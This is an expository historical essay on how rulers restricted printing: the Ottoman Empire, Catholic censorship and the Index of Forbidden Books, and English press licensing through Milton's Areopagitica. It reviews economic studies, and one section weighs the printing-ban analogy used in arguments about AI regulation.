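If γ is negative, printing undermines legitimacy, and revenue rises with θ only until θ reaches −1/γ. The ruler's best policy therefore depends on the value of −1/γ. The figures below are invented and assume that free printing would double output (θ* = 2) and that revenue without printing is 100.

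| Effect on legitimacy (γ) | Revenue with no printing | Revenue with limited printing (θ = 1.25) | Revenue with free printing (θ = 2) | Ruler's best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 100 | 117 | 156 | Allow it freely |
| −0.8 | 100 | 102 | 90 | Allow some uses |
| −1.5 | 100 | 86 | 45 | Ban it |

Coşgel and colleagues argue that γ was strongly negative in the early Ottoman Empire because printing would have weakened the religious scholars who persuaded the public to obey the ruler and pay taxes. These scholars taught by word of mouth, and a student had to read a text aloud to a teacher to gain the authority to pass it on. Printed books would have let people learn without them. The ruler also has to pay for enforcement, and banning printing in a whole script is cheaper than inspecting every title.

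The model also explains why the Ottomans adopted guns quickly, since guns strengthened the army, another source of the sultan's authority. In the model, European kings had less reason to suppress printing because they already depended less on the Church for their legitimacy. By the eighteenth century, provincial notables could also win loyalty for the sultan, so he could allow a press.

This is a coherent account of why a ruler might forgo a profitable technology, and the licence of 1727 seems to fit the middle row of the table. But nobody has measured γ, and if it can take any value, the model can fit a ban, a licence or complete freedom. Coşgel and colleagues add that the sultans had seen what printing did to the Church in Europe. That cannot explain the supposed decrees of 1485 and 1515, which both came before Luther's revolt of 1517.

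The scholars' behaviour also fits the theory poorly. Başaran shows that senior members of the religious establishment revived Müteferrika's press after his death in 1747, and that others edited and corrected books for later presses. They may have been happy to print dictionaries and histories because these did not threaten their teaching, but they clearly did not oppose the press itself.

### Scribes, type and readers

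European visitors most often attributed the delay in printing to concern for the copyists' livelihood. Jonas Otter, who knew Müteferrika in the 1730s, heard from devout Muslims that printing God's word would be a sin, but he thought the real reason for excluding religious books was to leave the copyists some work. Copyists alone could hardly have delayed printing for so long, since the scribes' guild in Paris delayed it by only 20 years. Ottoman rulers must have sympathised with the copyists or seen little to gain from printing.

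Religious feeling probably mattered most in the case of the Qur'an. Sabev attributes to the Austrian envoy Busbecq a sixteenth-century remark that the Turks believed their scriptures "would no longer be scriptures if they were printed" (as translated in Pearse, *Printing banned by Islam?*, 2009). One objection was that a press would squeeze the sacred pages, which officials eventually overcame by pointing out that bookbinders had always pressed Qur'ans. The first officially approved Ottoman printed Qur'an appeared in 1874 and was produced by lithography, which reproduces handwriting.

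Arabic was also difficult to print because its letters join and change shape according to their position, so a printer needs several hundred different pieces of type. Catholic missionaries took a press with 349 different pieces to Isfahan, in Persia, in 1628 or 1629, but apparently never printed a book in Arabic script. However, printers in Italy had produced an Arabic prayer book by 1514. The difficulty may explain why early printed Arabic books were expensive and full of errors, but it does not explain a delay of two centuries.

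Weak demand is easier to document because Sabev found the inventory of Müteferrika's property. Sabev estimates that Müteferrika published about 9,700 copies of sixteen titles, fewer than earlier estimates of 12,000 or more. When Müteferrika died, 2,976 copies were unsold, so he had disposed of roughly two-thirds in 17 years, or about 400 a year.

His books cost about 11 piasters on average when they first appeared, while the manuscripts in his own collection were worth about 3 piasters each. The dictionary cost 40 piasters, as much as his horse was worth. This comparison overstates how expensive printing was, since many of his titles were large works that cost even more in manuscript.

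The sales figures are also poor evidence of demand for books he was not allowed to print. Ottoman readers mostly owned religious works, and the licence reserved those for copyists. The calligrapher Osman Zeki Bey and his sons made a fortune when he printed the Qur'an in the 1870s and 1880s, in a single run of 6,000.

Sabev's own explanation, according to the publisher's summary of *Waiting for Muteferrika*, is that the empire lacked a printer who was capable, eager and trusted by the authorities. Istanbul had capable printers from 1493, but they were Jews and Christians. This explanation fits the evidence for a restriction on non-Muslims better than a general ban does, though it doesn't explain why no Muslim learned the trade sooner. Sabev points out that handwritten books met most scholarly needs, so Muslims may have had little reason to learn it.

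Two facts count against the view that a sultan's decree was the main cause of printing's late start. Persia had its own rulers, but Arabic-script printing for Muslims did not take hold there until 1817–18. There was also little unmet demand for printing when the Ottomans licensed it in 1727. Princeton University Library (2009) counts only 24 books printed on Müteferrika's press by 1794, and Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, dates the real beginning of printing in the empire's Turkish- and Arabic-speaking regions to the nineteenth century.

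### What the delay cost

Historians generally put Ottoman literacy at 2–3% around 1800, compared with 10–30% in Western Europe as early as the sixteenth century. Late printing is an obvious possible cause, but low literacy also gave printers fewer customers, and Coşgel and colleagues acknowledge that cause and effect may run both ways. In Korea, an easy alphabet did not produce mass literacy until a government made teaching it a priority, which suggests that schools mattered at least as much as printing.

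Research summarised in Broadstreet's *Ottoman Governance and Development* links the delay in printing to lower education and skill in Ottoman-ruled Europe. It treats the press as necessary but not sufficient for mass literacy. However, a restriction on Arabic type does not explain the delay there well, because most people in the region were Christians who used other scripts. Bulgaria had no press until the nineteenth century. Until then, Greek monasteries and schools kept copying theology by hand because they suspected that books printed in the West contained Catholic distortions.

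The harm that the lack of printing did to learning is clearest for maps. Copyists can reproduce a text tolerably well, but a map loses accuracy each time it is redrawn. In the seventeenth century, the geographer Kātib Çelebi complained that without printing it was hard to illustrate even a single page. For other subjects, scholars had libraries and a busy trade in second-hand manuscripts, and nobody can say which discoveries they would have made with more books.

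The dynasty survived until 1922, but the lack of printing did not make it secure. Rebels killed or deposed four sultans between 1622 and 1703, before any Muslim press existed. In 1730, three years after the licence, another revolt overthrew Ahmed III and led to the execution of the grand vizier who had backed Müteferrika. Rising food prices and new taxes for a war with Persia were the immediate causes. Müteferrika went on printing under the next sultan, so the revolt cannot have been chiefly about the press. There is also no sign that his books encouraged it.

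### The printing ban in arguments about AI

At a business forum in Abu Dhabi in November 2023, Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, said that the Middle East had "overregulated" the printing press and banned it for 200 years (Hetzner 2023, *World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers*). He attributed the ban to calligraphers who feared for their jobs, religious scholars who warned of fake Qur'ans, and advisers to the sultan who wanted to see what the unfamiliar technology did to other societies first.

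The evidence for a 200-year ban is poor, and there was certainly no ban on all printing, since Jewish presses operated in Istanbul throughout. Al Olama's claims about worries over jobs and corrupted texts are better supported, but these worries appear in the record mostly in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, not at the court of Selim I in 1515. Nothing in the sources Sabev assembles resembles the advisers' plan to wait and see.

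Selim conquered Syria and Egypt in the two years after 1515, and when a sultan later licensed a press, the sciences were among the subjects it could print. Both facts count against the further claim in Hetzner's article that the empire rejected mathematics and science in 1515 and so lost its place as a leading centre of culture. The licence offers a better-supported warning for AI policy, because the copyists could not stop the new technology but still kept the most profitable part of the market for well over a century.

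In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, likened limiting access to AI on security grounds to limiting the printing press in the fifteenth century, and called it "medieval obscurantism" (transcribed by Belshaw, 2026, in *On the importance of Open Source AI*). In June 2026, at a technology fair in Paris, he compared the US order barring foreigners from two Anthropic models to a ban on the press. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) quotes him as saying that printing let everyone in Europe read the Bible and "made people smarter".

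The doubts about the Ottoman decrees do not affect LeCun's argument, because he does not mention the Ottomans. But the Ottoman record counts against his suggestion that access to printing was enough to spread knowledge. Bulgarians had no press, although there was no known ban on printing in their own script. Muslims in Istanbul could buy Avicenna in print for much less than in manuscript, but few did.

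## Printing, the Reformation and Catholic censorship

Printed books sold far better in western Europe than in Istanbul. Johann Gutenberg's Bible was on sale in Mainz by 1455, and *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2012) puts the number of books printed by 1500 at nearly eight million. By then, sixty of Europe's hundred largest cities had a press. Printing and cheaper paper cut the price of books by about 85%.

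In 1517 Martin Luther, a theology professor at Wittenberg in Saxony, attacked the Catholic Church's sale of indulgences, certificates that were supposed to reduce God's punishment for sins. His protest grew into the Reformation, which split western Christianity. Emperor Charles V banned Luther's books in 1521 but could not suppress them in most of Germany. The Church's Index of Forbidden Books, issued a generation later, was much more effective in Italy.

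### The Church as a customer

Churchmen welcomed the press at first. They ordered service books, devotional works and indulgences, along with propaganda for a crusade against the Ottomans, and some monasteries gave printers a place to work.

Popes soon began to censor print, but only piecemeal. In 1479 Sixtus IV let the rector of Cologne's university punish people who printed or sold heretical books (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2021, *Freedom of the Press?*). In 1501 Alexander VI told bishops and inquisitors to stop the printing of forbidden books in Cologne, Mainz, Trier and Magdeburg. Catholic Answers' *Censorship of Books* distinguishes examining a book before publication from prohibiting it afterwards. Leo X ordered examination before publication throughout the Catholic world in 1515, but this had little effect in Germany. No pope published a general list of forbidden books until 1559,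 so even printers who wanted to obey could not always tell which books were forbidden.

### The Edict of Worms

At the imperial assembly at Worms in April 1521, Luther refused to withdraw his writings. In May the emperor issued an edict that made Luther an outlaw. It forbade anyone to print, sell, buy, read or own his books, and ordered officials to burn them.

Charles had no officials of his own to search print shops across Germany, so he depended on the rulers of the Holy Roman Empire's hundreds of principalities, bishoprics and self-governing cities to carry out the edict. Luther's own prince, Frederick of Saxony, hid him in a castle, where Luther translated the New Testament into German. A Wittenberg printer published it in September 1522 and needed a second edition by December. Charles was in Spain for most of the 1520s. In 1524 the imperial assembly promised to enforce the edict only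 as far as possible, and in 1526 it let each ruler follow his own conscience.

The ban hurt printers where a ruler enforced it. Frederick's cousin, Duke George, governed the other half of Saxony and prohibited Luther's books there. In 1524 the council of Leipzig, his main printing city, complained that its printers faced ruin because they were forbidden to sell the books people wanted and could not even give away the Catholic ones. Printers in Wittenberg, about 65 kilometres away, could sell Luther's books freely.

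Books were also hard to suppress because of how they spread. Transport was expensive and there was no effective copyright, so a printer who wanted to sell a Wittenberg pamphlet usually reprinted it locally, which left the authorities no central stock to seize. A typical pamphlet was about eight pages long, easy to hide and suitable for reading aloud to people who could not read. According to Rubin, Luther's 30 publications between 1517 and 1520 sold more than 300,000 copies.

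Competition gave even printers who disliked Luther a reason to publish him. Suppose each printer in a region has a 90% chance of obeying a ban, whatever the others do. With one printer, the chance that nobody prints the banned book is 90%. With ten it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and with fifty it is about 0.5%. Real printers watch their rivals, so one who breaks the ban and makes money will probably tempt others to follow.

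The economists Dittmar and Seabold tested whether competition affected what printers published, using data on every European city with a press between 1454 and 1600. They found that competition among printers predicted what they published, and that cities with more Protestant printing saw more change in their institutions. Because competitive cities may have been more open to new ideas anyway, they also used the deaths of printers, which alter competition for reasons usually unrelated to local opinion. This is a better test, although a death also removes the influence of that printer's own convictions.

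### How much the press mattered

Rubin studied whether having a press made a city more likely to become Protestant. The data cover cities in central and western Europe, and record whether each had a press by 1500 and whether it was Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. Printers often settled in cities with a bishop or a university, where the Church was strong, so a simple comparison, in which cities with a press were less likely to convert, is misleading. Rubin therefore adjusted for bishops, universities and other differences between cities, including population, political status, and distance from Wittenberg and from Zurich, where Huldrych Zwingli led a separate reform movement.

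Rubin could not adjust for some differences between cities, such as how many people could read before printing, because nobody recorded them. Rubin therefore used distance from Mainz as an instrument, a variable that affects whether a city had a press but should not otherwise affect its religion. Presses spread outwards from Mainz because the first printers were Gutenberg's assistants and partners, who kept their recipe for type metal secret.

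To illustrate the method with invented figures, suppose that 60% of cities near Mainz had a press, compared with 40% of otherwise similar cities farther away, and that 35% of the near cities and 25% of the far ones became Protestant. If the presses explain the whole difference in religion, 20 extra presses per hundred cities led to 10 extra conversions, so each press raised a city's chance of converting by 10/20, or 50 percentage points.

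| Year | Effect of a press after adjusting for known differences | Effect using distance from Mainz |
|---|---|---|
| 1530 | Not statistically significant | 52.1 percentage points |
| 1560 | 9.4 percentage points | 43.6 percentage points |
| 1600 | 11.0 percentage points | 28.7 percentage points |

The journal version, Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, gives the effect by 1600 as at least 29 points.

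The figures in the right-hand column are much larger than those in the middle one. Rubin attributes this to the Church's influence, which attracted printers but also kept cities Catholic, hiding much of the effect of the press. This is plausible, but the size of the estimates depends heavily on the method. When Rubin used another standard technique, the results were weaker, and the estimate for 1600 was slightly negative, though not statistically different from zero. The direction of the effect in the early years is more believable than the figure of 52 points.

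Rubin also had to leave out regions where every city made the same choice, including Italy, Spain, England and Scandinavia. The estimates therefore come mostly from the Empire and its neighbours. Venice was one of the greatest printing centres in Europe but stayed Catholic, so a press alone was not enough to convert a city. *The reformation and the book* also warns that the German experience may not apply to other parts of Europe.

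### Luther's message and the rulers' interests

Comparing cities with and without presses cannot show how much Luther's message mattered, because the message was the same in all of them. A century earlier the Bohemian preacher Jan Hus had made similar attacks on the Church, which burned him in 1415. His followers had only preaching and handwritten texts to spread their ideas, but they took over most of Bohemia and defeated several crusades. Some historians think the movement remained local because it had no press. Its history shows that a popular heresy could win a kingdom without printing, though it may have needed printing to spread across half a continent.

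Rubin's data also cannot show what each ruler hoped to gain. Princes and city councils that broke with Rome could confiscate Church property and appoint their own clergy. *Religious Competition and Reallocation* (Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman, 2017) describes a bargain in which religious authorities supported rulers in exchange for control over resources, much as in the model of the Ottoman sultans and their religious scholars. Once a rival church existed, rulers could demand better terms, and a very large amount of wealth moved from religious to secular uses.

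From 1555 the Peace of Augsburg formally let most princes choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their territories. A city's religion in 1560 or 1600 was therefore often its ruler's decision, which may be one reason the estimated effect of the press shrinks over time. Printing probably helped create the public support that made it safe for rulers to break with Rome, but it did not give them their motive for doing so.

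### How the Index worked

Catholic censorship was more likely to succeed where governments cooperated. The first printed lists of banned books were local, issued by the University of Paris in 1544, the University of Louvain in 1546 and Venice in 1549. Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman Index in 1559. It condemned about 1,000 writings, more than half of which contained nothing against religion but were by authors who had left the Church. Printers and booksellers objected strongly.

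A revised Index appeared in 1564, after the Council of Trent, the assembly that reformed the Catholic Church. It had ten general rules and a list in three parts: authors whose works were all forbidden, individual books by Catholic authors, and anonymous works.

Comino, Galasso and Graziano explain in *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity* that Venice's printers faced minimal censorship until 1547, when a shift in the European balance of power changed the city's relationship with the papacy. Venice later cooperated more with the Church. Its officials inspected books at the customs house and in shops and warehouses, fined the owners of banned ones and burned the copies. The Church could also excommunicate readers of banned books and confiscate their property.

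Many books were too useful or too popular to ban completely, so censors removed the offending parts, a practice known as expurgation. The approved 1573 edition of Boccaccio's *Decameron* turned many of the sinful monks and nuns into laypeople but kept most of the sins. Copernicus's book argued that the Earth moves round the Sun, and in 1616 the Church suspended it until it could be corrected. In 1620 the Church published a short list of changes for owners to make by hand. The historian Owen Gingerich examined almost every surviving copy of the first two editions. He found the changes in more than half of the copies that had been in Italy but in hardly any of those elsewhere, even in Catholic France and Spain.

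Expurgation was often too slow for scholars. Hannah Marcus's *Forbidden Knowledge* (2020) shows that Italian physicians successfully applied for licences to read banned medical books, many by Protestants. A licence named the reader and usually expired after a few years. This early form of gated access let the Church keep the benefits of Protestant medicine while denying the books to everyone else. The system favoured people with connections and could do little for readers who did not already know that a book existed.

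The Church also controlled access to the Bible in everyday languages. Reading Religion's *Church, Censorship and Reform in the Early Modern Hapsburg Netherlands* reports that the pope's representative in Brussels preferred the 1564 Index to later ones because it left more decisions about this access to local clergy.

Some printers benefited from the system. The University of Oregon's *Catholic Reformation* gives the example of Christophe Plantin of Antwerp, who published more than forty editions of an officially approved prayer book. A printer with such a licence had good reason not to risk it by selling heretical books.

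### What the Index did to printing

Becker and colleagues matched the sixteenth-century indexes to a catalogue of about 710,000 editions published between 1452 and 1650. Some 96,000 of these were by authors whom the Church had condemned. For each index, the study took cities within 500 kilometres and calculated how an author's chance of being printed there changed:

effect = (listed authors after − listed authors before) − (unlisted authors after − unlisted authors before).

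Subtracting the change for unlisted authors removes general trends, such as a local slump in printing. In the table of main results, the last three columns are in percentage points, and the starting chance is an average for all the cities.

| Index | Listed author's chance of being printed in a given city and decade, before the index | Change in all cities | Change inside the index's own jurisdiction | Change outside it |
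|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, 1544 | 2.3% | −1.5 | −2.1 | −1.3 |
| Louvain, 1546 | 2.6% | −1.3 | −2.5 | −1.0 |
| Venice, 1549 | 1.9% | −1.4 | −3.0 | −1.2 |
| Rome, 1559 | 0.5% | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

The Paris index cut the printing of listed authors by about two-thirds, and the Venetian one by nearly three-quarters. The evidence for the Roman Index is weaker, because its estimated effect is only just distinguishable from zero and the number of editions did not clearly fall. By 1559 hardly any printer near Rome was publishing Protestants, so the reduction came mainly from other authors. In Spain the indexes had little left to suppress, because the Inquisition had been pursuing heretics since the late fifteenth century.

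Becker and colleagues conclude that indexes worked only inside their own jurisdictions, but their figures show effects outside them too, though usually smaller ones. Censorship in Paris also sent some of the book trade to Lyon and other provincial cities, where the theologians' rules were impractical to enforce, and to the Netherlands.

The catalogue may also exaggerate the fall, because it can include only editions that left some trace, and censors burned books. Printers of banned works sometimes put a false city on the title page, which would make an Italian edition look foreign. These problems probably do not explain a fall of two-thirds, but they make the exact figure less certain.

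#### City growth

The same study links censorship to slower city growth. Cities where banned authors' share of printing rose by one standard deviation more after 1550 had about 7.5% more people in 1600. This is only a correlation. For example, a port with many foreign merchants might both grow quickly and print more freely.

The working paper's definition of the change is also a problem. It subtracts the later share from the earlier one, so a positive result would mean that cities which gave up banned authors grew faster. This may just be a mistake in the formula, but the finding is weak evidence until someone resolves it.

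Becker and colleagues also found that German-speaking cities that printed more banned books attracted more notable people. This held in Catholic cities but not in Protestant ones, as expected if Protestant cities ignored the Index. But scholars who moved to a city may have brought the banned books with them. In a later summary, Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2022) call censorship "a mixed blessing for the Catholic Church", because it reduced dissent but drove away creative people.

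### What happened to Italian learning

Italian scholars led Europe around 1500 but had fallen well behind by 1700. *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (Blasutto and de la Croix, 2023) measured the decline by listing members of Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750 and counting their publications in modern library catalogues. The median published scholar in Italy had 93 publications in 1470–1539 but 27 in 1680–1749. In Great Britain and Ireland, the median rose from 77 to 137.

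The Church censored at least one work by 11% of the Italian scholars from 1470 to 1539, usually retrospectively. For scholars from 1680 to 1749, the share was 5%. Censored scholars were much more widely published than the rest, though the gap narrowed. Blasutto and de la Croix argue that talented people increasingly chose safe subjects. One was Michelangelo Ricci, a capable Roman mathematician who left the field for Church law.

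To estimate how much of the decline was due to censorship, they built a model with two kinds of knowledge, one acceptable to the Church and one revolutionary. Let C and R be the quality of each kind, and m the share of printers who publish revolutionary books. The next generation inherits

- C′ = (1 + ν) × μ × (1 − m) × C
- R′ = (1 + ν) × μ × m × R

where μ is the number of books people can afford and ν is how much each generation adds to what it has read. Better books attract more printers, and more printers make that kind of knowledge improve faster. A modest loss can therefore grow. In a simplified version where the two kinds start out equal, removing 18% of revolutionary books in every generation reduces their share from 50% to 45%, then 36%, then 20%.

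Blasutto and de la Croix estimate that the Church removed about 18%. In their model, this reduced the share of revolutionary authors from 52% to 29% by 1680–1749. Without censorship, the share would have risen to 62%. They conclude that the average log of publications per scholar would have been 43% higher without censorship, with different assumptions giving results between 27% and 59%. Preventing Italy's economic decline would have raised the average by only 12%.

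Because the 43% is a percentage of a logarithm, it implies a much larger percentage difference in the number of publications. Italy's average log in the last period was 3.40, or about 30 publications. A log 43% higher would be 4.88, or about 130 publications, which is more than four times as many and above the British equivalent of about 106. Even the lowest estimate, 27%, implies about 75.

There are reasons to doubt an effect this large. The counts include every later edition of a scholar's work, so they measure lasting fame as much as output. The model assumes that revolutionary knowledge would have kept improving if the Church had not censored it, and it leaves out much else that happened in Italy, including the effect of foreign rule on universities. Its predictions fit the British figures fairly well, but it treats Britain as free of censorship, when England licensed its press for most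 of the period.

The evidence that censorship did some damage is stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of how much. The Church targeted many of the best authors, and Galileo's trial in 1633 discouraged others from studying astronomy. Scholarship also declined in Spain and Portugal, where the Inquisition was powerful. But France was Catholic and had its own censors, and French scholars' median publications fell only from 83 to 62. How strictly a state censored, and which subjects it censored, probably mattered more than whether it was Catholic.

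### Why Italy stayed Catholic

Protestantism won followers in Italy. The most successful book of the Italian reform movement, *The Benefit of Christ's Death*, was published in Venice in 1543, and a former bishop claimed that 40,000 copies had been sold there within six years. Censors destroyed so many copies that scholars thought the book was lost until one turned up in a Cambridge college in the nineteenth century.

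The Roman Index, however, came too late to be the main reason Protestantism failed in Italy. The pope set up the Roman Inquisition in 1542, and two of the movement's leading preachers, Bernardino Ochino and Peter Martyr Vermigli, fled the country that year. Arrests and executions had badly weakened the movement by 1559, when the Index appeared. Spain, a firmly Catholic power, ruled Milan, Naples and Sicily, and Italy's great families had less to gain from breaking with a Church that gave their sons bishoprics and sometimes made them pope.

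In France, which lacked these other conditions, a list of banned books did little to stop Protestantism. The Paris index of 1544 cut local printing of banned authors by about as much as the Venetian one did, but Protestant churches spread rapidly in France in the 1550s. French Protestants got books from Geneva, just over the border, and powerful nobles protected them. The Index probably helped to keep Italy Catholic by making it harder for the defeated Protestant movement there to revive.

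### War and persecution

The violence that followed the Reformation is the strongest historical argument that wide access to a technology can do terrible harm. In the German Peasants' War of 1524–1526, rebels demanded an end to serfdom and the right to choose their own pastors. Printers issued about 25 editions of the rebels' main manifesto, the Twelve Articles, within a few months. The lords' armies killed perhaps 70,000 to 100,000 people.

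According to Rubin, the Habsburgs burned nearly 2,000 Protestants between 1523 and 1555 while trying to suppress the movement in the Low Countries. The French Wars of Religion (1562–1598) probably caused at least two million deaths, including those from hunger and disease. The Thirty Years' War (1618–1648), which began as a conflict between Protestants and Catholics in the Empire, killed perhaps five million people or more.

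Print also spread ideas that led to persecution with the Church's approval. In 1486 Heinrich Kramer, an inquisitor, published the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a guide to finding and prosecuting witches. "Ideational diffusion and the great witch hunt in Central Europe" (2024), a study of more than 500 cities by Kerice Doten-Snitker, Steven Pfaff and Yuan Hsiao, found that witch trials became more likely after new editions of the manual appeared nearby. European courts executed some 40,000 to 50,000 people for witchcraft, mostly after 1560. The Index did not prevent this, because the Church never put the *Malleus* on it.

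It is hard to say how many of these deaths would have happened without printing. The Hussite wars of the 1420s were also savage, though no one in Bohemia had a press. Political rivalry prolonged the later wars, in which Catholic France eventually fought alongside Protestant Sweden against the Catholic Habsburgs. The burnings in the Low Countries were an attempt at control, and anger at them contributed to the Dutch revolt against Spain.

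Still, printing probably made the wars much larger. Hus's movement was mostly confined to Bohemia and its neighbours. Luther's reached hundreds of territories before anyone could contain it, and each one that converted gave Protestants another ruler with an army. Italy's strict control may have spared it a religious civil war, though Spanish dominance also kept the peace. The Empire had no lasting settlement between the churches until 1648, 127 years after the Edict of Worms.

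## Press licensing in England, 1538 to 1695

From 1557, the English Crown relied on the leading London printers and booksellers to search for illegal books, and protected their monopoly in return. This is an unusually clear example of a ruler and an industry sharing control of a technology. The Catholic Church instead relied on inquisitors, bishops and friendly governments to enforce its lists of banned books.

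The system depended on licensing, a rule that printing needs permission in advance. The idea was older than the press, and Harvey (2005), in *Law and the Regulation of Communications Technologies*, traces it to a church council at Oxford in 1407, which required examiners' approval before anyone copied a book on theology by hand. Henry VIII applied the idea to printing in a 1538 proclamation that also banned the import of English books printed abroad. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on Henrician Proclamation 1538*, treats the proclamation as the precedent for all later English licensing.

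### How the Crown and the printers shared control

In 1557 Queen Mary I, who was trying to make England Catholic again, gave a charter to the Stationers' Company, the guild of London's printers, bookbinders and booksellers. From then on, only its members and people with a royal grant could print anything for sale in England. The charter, as given in *The History and Antiquities of London, Westminster, Southwark, and Parts Adjacent*, let the Company's officers search any printer's or bookseller's premises "as often as they please" and burn illegal books.

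A member of the Stationers' Company who wanted to publish a book got the Company's permission and entered the title in its register. This gave the member the sole and permanent right to print the book, and the Company's court fined anyone who infringed it. Authors who were not members could not hold this right. Separately, from 1559, a church commission was supposed to approve what books said.

Historians disagree about who wanted the charter, as Deazley (2008) explains in *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557*. Some see it as an instrument of censorship because its preamble condemns seditious and heretical books. Others think the guild wanted ordinary commercial privileges, which it had first requested in 1542. The second view fits the early years better. Mary's Protestant successor, Elizabeth I, confirmed the charter without removing its commitment to Catholic doctrine. Only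 about 50 of the 1,600 titles entered between 1557 and 1571 had a recorded licence from the authorities.

Elizabeth also gave favoured people exclusive rights to whole classes of books, such as Bibles, law books and almanacs. By 1577 no more than ten stationers controlled the most profitable classes. One printer, Robert Bourne, complained that the other printers had little left to print but ballads and "toyes". Another, John Wolfe, printed other people's titles and argued that anyone could print any lawful book, whatever the queen commanded. He went to prison in 1582, but soon settled in return for membership of the Company and a share in the rights to the ABC, a children's reading book.

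In May 1586 the holders of these privileges told the government that heresy and treason would spread if everyone could print, but not if "onlie knowne men" did. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1586*, identifies this as the first time the stationers presented themselves as guardians of the press. The following month the Star Chamber, a royal court that sat without a jury, issued a decree with these main rules:

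- Everyone who owned a press had to register it with the Company.
- Nobody could set up a press outside London, except in Oxford and Cambridge.
- Nobody could add a press until the archbishop of Canterbury and the bishop of London thought the number of printers had fallen far enough.
- The archbishop and the bishop had to see books before anyone printed them.
- The Company's officers could seize illegal presses and type, and had to smash them before giving back the pieces.

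The Star Chamber also punished people who broke the Stationers' Company's own rules, so someone who pirated a schoolbook could be tried in the same court as someone who printed sedition.

William Laud, the archbishop of Canterbury, helped to draft a stricter decree, issued in July 1637. According to History of Information, it limited the number of master printers to twenty, restricted how many presses and apprentices each could have, and required a new licence even for reprints.

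| Measure | What the Crown gained | What the Company gained |
|---|---|---|
| Charter of 1557 | Searchers it did not have to pay | A near-monopoly of printing |
| Decree of 1586 | Presses in only three towns, and bishops to read the books | Fewer competitors, and a royal court to enforce its rules |
| Decree of 1637 | Only twenty master printers to watch | Protection for those twenty from new rivals |
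| Licensing Act of 1662 | Parliament's authority, and royal messengers who could make searches | Confirmation of its members' rights in their titles |

The cap and the privileges worked together. As in Germany, a ban was harder to enforce when more printers could break it, but a cap alone was not enough. In an invented example, if twenty printers each have a 90% chance of obeying, the chance that nobody prints the banned book is only 12%. If each also has a privilege worth protecting and is 99% likely to obey, that chance rises to 82%. The arrangement hurt the journeymen who could never own a press and the readers who had to pay high prices for books.

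### How well it worked

Harvey calls the Tudor and early Stuart controls unsuccessful, and thinks the Star Chamber decrees were mainly trade regulation that the stationers wanted. Puritans certainly found ways round the controls. In April 1588 the Company's searchers destroyed the press of Robert Waldegrave, a Puritan printer. By October he was printing the Marprelate tracts, satirical attacks on the bishops, on a secret press that moved between country houses. Waldegrave already opposed the bishops, but the raid left him with little to lose. Dutch towns also supplied English Puritans with books throughout the period.

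The official readers missed many books. Deazley cites the historian Cyndia Clegg, who found that only 3% of the titles in the Company's register had church approval in the 1560s, rising to 42% in the 1580s. Clegg also estimates that the authorities acted against fewer than 1% of the books printed between 1603 and 1625, by trying to suppress them or to punish people for them.

That low figure could mean that censorship was light, or that writers avoided trouble. Hill, in *The printing explosion 1640-1660*, argues that censorship worked only intermittently but still made authors hold back. Hill cites Joseph Mede, a scholar of biblical prophecy who did not risk publishing his speculations under Laud. Mede had printed a Latin version in 1627, so he was probably avoiding a version that ordinary people could read. Parliament had such a version published in 1643.

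### The collapse of 1641

Charles I ruled without Parliament from 1629 until 1640, when he needed money to fight a Scottish revolt. The Parliament that met that November soon opposed his government, and in July 1641 it abolished the Star Chamber and the High Commission, the church court that supervised licensing. The Company kept its charter but no longer had a powerful court to support it.

The number of surviving titles rose from just over 600 a year in the 1630s to 848 in 1640, according to a history excerpted by Far Outliers (2023). In *The end of censorship*, Clegg (2009) quotes David Cressy's figures of 2,177 for 1641 and 4,188 for 1642, a total that no later year matched before the eighteenth century.

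Some of this rise could be an illusion, because a London bookseller named George Thomason began collecting pamphlets at this time and saved many that might otherwise have disappeared. His collection has about 24,000 items (Peacey 2024, *Collecting Revolution*). It includes 721 of the titles from 1641 and 2,134 of those from 1642. Excluding all of these would still leave 1,456 titles for 1641 and 2,054 for 1642, far more than in 1640. However, counting titles exaggerates the growth in printing, since an eight-page pamphlet counts as much as a Bible.

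Most historians attribute the surge in publishing to the end of censorship. Clegg notes that two specialists in the book trade, D. F. McKenzie and Sheila Lambert, have challenged this explanation. People also had far more to write about in 1641 than in 1639, and more reason to buy what others wrote.

#### Did print cause the Civil War?

The surge in print came too late to have started the crisis, and the same political collapse that led to war also freed the press. The Scottish revolt began with a riot in Edinburgh against the king's new prayer book on 23 July 1637, twelve days after the Star Chamber issued its strictest decree on printing. The Scots sent printed propaganda into England, some of it from Dutch presses, but their army did more to force Charles to call Parliament.

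Print probably made it harder for the king and Parliament to settle the crisis before fighting began in August 1642. After Catholics in Ireland rebelled in October 1641, London pamphlets wildly exaggerated how many Protestants they had killed. This fed the fear of a Catholic plot just as the king and Parliament were arguing over who should command the army to put down the rebellion. In December the Commons printed the Grand Remonstrance, its long list of complaints against the king, and some members were shocked that it had appealed to the public. Printed petitions also showed people how many others shared their views, which censorship had kept them from knowing.

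### Milton and the return of licensing

Parliament also wanted to control the press. The stationers were losing money to pirates and petitioned for new controls, and in June 1643 Parliament restored licensing under its own authority. *De facto freedom, de facto authority* (Mendle, 2009) describes this as the old partnership between state and stationers, revised in Parliament's interest.

The poet John Milton had published an unlicensed pamphlet in favour of divorce, and in August 1644 the Company named him in a petition for stricter enforcement. Milton replied in November with *Areopagitica*, also unlicensed, a pamphlet written as a speech to Parliament. In it he calls licensing a Catholic invention and pictures the approvals on an Italian title page as priests bowing to one another in a piazza while the author waits to learn whether his book will go "to the press or to the sponge". Mark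 Rose discusses the passage in a chapter of *Privilege and Property*, edited by Deazley, Kretschmer and Bently.

Milton also had practical objections. He argued that bad ideas spread by conversation as well as by books, so a censor would have to regulate songs and dinner parties too. He also thought the job of licenser was so tedious that no one educated enough to do it well would want it. Above all, he thought that people find the truth by testing it against error, which they can't do if a licenser removes the error.

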